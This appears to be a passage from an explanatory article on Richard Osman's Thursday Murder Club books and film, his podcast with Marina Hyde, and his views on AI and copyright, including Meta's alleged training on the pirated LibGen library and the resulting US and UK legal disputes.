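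The film had 24.7 million views worldwide in its first four days on Netflix, which counts views by dividing total viewing time by the film's length. It ranked second among English-language films, behind KPop Demon Hunters, which had 30.1 million views in its eleventh week, according to Dillon (2025), in *Top 10 Movies and Shows on Netflix*. The website What's on Netflix called it a "middling start". In *Pierce Brosnan's New Crime Comedy Is No Match For KPop Demon Hunters* (2025), /Film reported positive reviews but said the film had not quite found its audience. Like the books, it was much more popular in Britain than elsewhere.

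Columbus said he would happily make one or two more films, and Mirren hoped to return. A year later there was no sign of a sequel.

### A second series and more adaptations

Osman started a second series because he wanted his characters to "jump out of aeroplanes or fire submachine guns", as he told Grenby, which is difficult for people in a Kent retirement village. In We Solve Murders (2024), Amy, Rosie and Amy's father-in-law Steve, a retired policeman, chase a criminal who disguises his emails with ChatGPT. The story moves between South Carolina, St Lucia, Ireland and Dubai, but Steve would much rather be at his village pub quiz. Jones thought Steve's drinking friends were a lot like the Thursday Murder Club, and that fans would not have to miss the old series for long.

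The Impossible Fortune, the fifth Thursday Murder Club novel, came out on 25 September 2025. It begins at a wedding, where a guest tells Elizabeth that somebody is trying to kill him. The book went to number one in Britain and also topped the New York Times combined fiction list, according to Mushens Entertainment's *THE IMPOSSIBLE FORTUNE holds top spot for a third week*. The paperback topped the British chart in May 2026.

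*We Chase Shadows*, the second book about Amy, Steve and Rosie, starts with a body on the steps of an Italian villa. HMV lists the British publication date as 10 September 2026, and the American edition followed on 15 September. If his 2022 deal with Viking still stands, Osman owes the publisher one more novel, the sixth in the Thursday Murder Club series.

Netflix is developing We Solve Murders as a six-part series. Osman confirmed this on the BBC's The One Show in September 2026, but Netflix had not yet officially ordered the series, according to Telly Visions' *Netflix Is Going All In on Richard Osman’s ‘We Solve Murders’*. He has also been working on a Thursday Murder Club stage play with the writer Tom Basden, which Amblin is due to produce. The play will have a new story, so people who have read all the novels won't already know who did it.

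## What does he argue on his podcast and about AI?

Osman has stopped presenting quizzes, but he still talks about television twice a week on The Rest Is Entertainment, a podcast he hosts with the Guardian columnist Marina Hyde. It began on 28 November 2023, his 53rd birthday. Its producer, Goalhanger, also makes The Rest Is History and The Rest Is Politics.

### The Rest Is Entertainment

The main weekly episode usually lasts 30 to 50 minutes and covers news from television, film, books and theatre, mostly in Britain. In the other episode, the hosts answer listeners' questions, including some about the hosts' own careers. Osman, a former producer, has pitched programmes to channels, run panel shows and seen his own formats fail, so he can answer by explaining the decisions behind what viewers see.

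By June 2024 the podcast had 2 million downloads a month, but a listener who downloads every episode counts eight or nine times. Each episode therefore averages no more than about 250,000 downloads, far below the audience for House of Games. But a podcast with two hosts is cheap to make, and this one has several sources of income. Sky sponsors it, which is slightly awkward because the hosts discuss Sky's programmes and its rivals. Listeners can also pay to join a club that offers bonus episodes, no advertisements and early access to tickets for live shows.

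In December 2024, soon after their 100th episode, Osman and Hyde took the podcast to the Royal Albert Hall. The evening was closer to a variety show than a recording, with songs, quizzes and appearances by Alexander Armstrong and Nitro from Gladiators. Chris Bennion of The Telegraph called it "cheerfully ramshackle", while James Marriott of The Times thought it "a proper show".

One episode from spring 2025 is fairly typical. The hosts asked whether Last One Laughing, a hit for Amazon, meant that streaming companies had finally worked out how to make great television comedy. In the show, comedians shut in a room together try not to laugh. The format came from Japan, and Osman spent years adapting imported formats like it at Endemol. Jimmy Carr, who hosts the British version, also hosted 8 Out of 10 Cats when Osman was its executive producer. Osman therefore knows the business well, but he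 is often talking about former colleagues.

They also asked why YouTube stars can't get their young fans to watch them on television, using a documentary series about the brothers Jake and Logan Paul as an example. The Rest Is Entertainment's summary of the episode refers to "reheated formats", which suggests the hosts blamed the programmes more than the fans.

Osman firmly prefers popular entertainment. He told Prospect in March 2025 that bestseller lists contain truths that critics would like people to ignore. In the same answer he admitted that books are not a meritocracy and that great ones go unread. These views are compatible as long as high sales show only that many readers enjoyed a book, not that books with low sales were worse.

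### From the ChatGPT villain to "the artisanal hand"

According to Prospect, Osman predicted early on that AI could have a massive impact on the arts and might replace writers and other creative people. By the time *We Solve Murders* came out in September 2024, he was making fun of AI.

The villain of that novel uses ChatGPT so that readers can see his messages without recognising him. In an NPR interview carried by the Ohio station WCBE, Osman explained that it is fun to take readers inside a killer's head but difficult to do so without giving away who the killer is, because people's word choices and jokes identify them. His killer also has to send a lot of emails, so he tells ChatGPT to rewrite everything in the words of an English gentleman.

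Osman said the device also let him make the point that ChatGPT "does iron us out". He said it could write a great letter to an electricity company but was never going to write a great novel. The plot is weak evidence for this, because the killer asked for a stock character's voice and got one. That shows little about what the software would produce if asked for something stranger. It was also bold to say "never" about the chatbots of 2024, which newer models have long since overtaken.

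He made a different argument to Prospect six months later. He said AI would bring many good things, again mentioning letters to the electricity company. But in journalism, film, music, books and television, he said, there was "a level" at which people like "the artisanal hand", so the individual human mind still had a future. This prediction about what audiences want could hold even if a machine did write a great novel, just as people still buy handmade pots when factory ones are good and cheaper. He limits the claim to "a level", though, which suggests that below it, where many writers earn their living, audiences may not care who made the work.

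### Meta and LibGen

The interview appeared on 11 March 2025. On 20 March The Atlantic published an article about Library Genesis (LibGen), an online collection of more than 7.5 million pirated books and 81 million research papers. The article reported evidence from an American lawsuit that Meta, Facebook's owner, had downloaded the collection to train its AI model Llama 3.

The main allegation was already public. In February, Locus' *AI News* (2025) had reported on court filings by authors including Richard Kadrey and Ta-Nehisi Coates. The filings quoted internal Meta records that called LibGen "a dataset we know to be pirated", and a memo that mentioned "escalation to MZ", meaning the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. The Atlantic's article included a search tool that let any author look for their own books. In *Authors Call for Compensation as Meta Faces Backlash Over AI Training*, the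 novelist and poet Dan Holloway mentioned finding two of his.

Osman's books were there as well. He responded publicly that copyright law is simple: anyone who wants to use an author's work has to ask permission, and using it without permission is breaking the law. He urged writers to band together against Meta, and Holloway described him as leading the charge.

He and Hyde discussed the dispute on the podcast on 1 April. Both had found their back catalogues in LibGen, but the published summary mentions only the "possibility" that Facebook had used the collection. This caution was sensible, because finding a book in LibGen proves that somebody pirated it, not that Meta trained on it. The company may have downloaded only part of the collection or filtered it afterwards.

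Osman also signed an open letter to Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary. The Society of Authors, a trade union for writers, published it as *Protect authors' livelihoods from the unlicensed use of their work*. Kazuo Ishiguro, Tom Stoppard, Val McDermid and Sarah Waters, among others, also signed it, and more than 51,000 people have since added their names online.

The signatories asked Nandy to summon senior Meta executives to Parliament, where they would have to do the following:

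- give a detailed response to the allegations of "wholesale copyright infringement";
- give "unequivocal assurances" that Meta would respect authors' copyright and not act unlawfully;
- promise to pay authors for all historic infringements.

The letter also called on the government to take "all action available" to protect authors' rights and incomes. The signatories wanted companies to get authors' consent and pay them for AI training, but did not ask for the training to end.

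Their main demand was hard to meet because, in practice, committees of MPs, not ministers, call witnesses to Parliament, and these committees have little power over people who live abroad. Zuckerberg turned down repeated invitations from one committee in 2018, during an earlier Facebook scandal.

### Is the law that simple?

Osman's rule is nearly right for a company that copies novels in Britain. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) confirms that copying a protected work generally requires the rights holder's permission. The exceptions most relevant to AI cover temporary copies and data mining for non-commercial research, and neither seems to suit a company building a commercial product from millions of novels. The law firm Simmons & Simmons, in *A masterclass in can-kicking* (2026), also concluded that copying for commercial AI training in Britain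 still requires a licence.

Copyright is territorial, so if a company copies a British novel in California, American law applies. In *AI, Meta and copyright infringement*, the Independent Publishers Guild called the American position uncertain but thought Meta was clearly in breach of UK law. That follows only if Meta did some of the copying in Britain, but the evidence cited in the Society of Authors letter comes from the American case.

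American law allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission as "fair use". Courts consider four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on its market. A use is more likely to be fair if it is "transformative", meaning that it does something new with the material. The Bookseller reported that Meta called Llama the "textbook definition of transformative fair use", arguing that the model serves a different purpose from the books and had not harmed their authors in any way that copyright law recognises.

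In June 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria of the US District Court for the Northern District of California largely agreed in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. Osman was not among the thirteen authors who had sued. Chhabria found that Meta's training was highly transformative and that the authors had not produced enough evidence of harm. But he stressed that he was not declaring Meta's training lawful in general. According to Publishers Weekly, he wrote that "these plaintiffs made the wrong arguments".

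Chhabria thought "market dilution" was the stronger argument. An AI system trained on novels might produce so many competing books that the originals sell fewer copies, even if it never repeats a sentence from them. This seems plausible for cosy crime, where readers get through a lot of books and expect certain ingredients. Osman would probably be among the last to suffer, since people look for his name, but a new crime writer without a television career would have more to worry about.

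### Copying pirated files and training on them

Osman's rule treats Meta's behaviour as a single act of using a book without permission. American judges have divided it into several acts. A company first obtains a copy of the book, possibly passing pieces of it to other people in the process, and then trains a model on the copy. A court can find the training lawful and still hold the company liable for how it obtained the copy.

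Judge William Alsup did roughly this in Bartz v. Anthropic, decided in the same week as Kadrey. He ruled that training was fair use but that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, would face a separate trial over the millions of pirated books it had kept. Anthropic settled that autumn for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. In LSE's *Dr Luke McDonagh quoted in Fortune Magazine on AI and Copyright Law*, McDonagh understood Alsup to suggest that a company could have bought a million digital books from Amazon and trained on them. That undermines Osman's position, because each author would receive one ordinary royalty and nobody would have asked permission.

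The remaining dispute in Kadrey is about sharing. Meta downloaded the books using BitTorrent, a system in which people swap pieces of a file, so downloaders normally upload as well. Meta says any uploading was an inherent part of the process and therefore covered by fair use. The publishers suing it in related cases reply that users can change the settings. Van der Sar, in *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense*, reported that a Meta engineer had written a script to stop uploading after a download finished, though apparently not during it. If so, Meta knew it could control at least some of the uploading.

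In September 2026 a magistrate judge ordered Meta to hand over records of every command typed on the servers it used for these downloads. The first trial over Meta's alleged book piracy, in a suit brought by the publisher Entrepreneur Media, will start on 3 May 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria moves the first Meta book-piracy trial up to May 3* (2026). Elsevier, Cengage, Hachette and other large publishers have also brought a class action against Meta, which will probably come before Judge Chhabria too, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria rules the publishers' transferred suit against Meta is related* (2026).

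Courts have not settled the question of training either. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reported that the Kadrey authors asked in June 2026 for permission to appeal, pointing out that judges had already disagreed. In October a different appeals court ruled against a defunct legal research company that had used a rival's material to build an AI product. The judges said this was not a generative AI case, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported that copyright lawyers expected others to test the reasoning in generative AI cases almost immediately.

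Osman was right that Meta had not asked permission, but he was mistaken in thinking this settled the legal question. He may have been making a moral argument in legal language. Many people would agree that a company worth over a trillion dollars should pay for the books it uses, regardless of how a court weighs the four fair use factors.

### What Britain has decided

When Osman signed the letter, the UK government's preferred option was to let AI companies train on copyright works unless the owner opted out. Most of the 11,520 responses to its consultation came from creative people and rights holders, and most respondents rejected this option. On 18 March 2026 the government dropped it as the preferred option but did not choose another, promising to gather more evidence first. A House of Lords committee had just recommended a "licensing-first" approach, according to the law firm DLA Piper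 (2026).

This leaves Osman's rule intact in Britain, but authors can't easily enforce it if they don't know who has used their books. It was only through an American lawsuit and a magazine's search tool that he and Hyde learned theirs had been used. Edward Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights* asked for a law requiring AI companies to disclose the works they train on. In August 2026 the government answered that it would look at best practice. Two months later Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture committee, had to write to ask which minister was in charge of the subject (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026).

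The courts may decide more than ministers do. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over an image generator. It dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training had happened in Britain, and it lost its argument that the model itself was an infringing copy. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reported that Getty was taking the case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026. A win for Getty could also help British novelists, because a company might be liable for bringing a model into Britain even if it had trained the model abroad.

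Some publishers have sold licences. HarperCollins made a deal that lets Microsoft train AI on some of its non-fiction, and authors can refuse to take part. This meets Osman's demand for permission, but an author who agrees can't easily change their mind later. Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, quoted him as saying that the material goes into the "large language pool", and added that there is no going back once a company has used it.

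### Do readers want the artisanal hand?

Osman's best-known remarks about AI and fiction date from 2024 and 2025. Since then, publishers have had to deal with novels suspected of being written by AI. In 2026 Hachette Book Group cancelled the American release of *Shy Girl*, a horror novel by Mia Ballard, after The New York Times approached it with what the paper said was evidence of AI use. *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns* (Wall, 2026) describes the case as an accusation and does not establish how much of the book, if any, came from AI.

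The cancellation supports Osman up to a point. A large publisher dropped a book it had already decided to sell, presumably because it thought readers or other authors would object. But the novelist Lionel Shriver noted that Shy Girl had a respectable 3.5 stars from readers on Goodreads, and asked why anyone should be put off by AI fiction if they can't tell the difference. If the accusation is true, many readers did not notice that a machine had smoothed the prose, and neither did Hachette until a newspaper called. Readers might then care about human authorship mainly when a label tells them about it, much as buyers of a handmade table may need the shop to tell them it is handmade.

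This doesn't test Osman's claim that AI will never write a great novel, since nobody seems to consider *Shy Girl* great. It is more worrying for novelists who write solid, enjoyable genre fiction. The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* reported that half of British novelists thought AI was likely to replace their work entirely, and that some feared their reputations would suffer if readers wrongly suspected them of using it.

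That fear looks reasonable. In November 2026 Kathryn O'Connor Mertens denied using AI to write her novel Wild Horse Country, after reports that her agent had dropped it. The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book* reported that she had drafts, handwritten notes and research to show she wrote it herself. Osman presumably has plenty of similar evidence if he keeps his characters' trial conversations.
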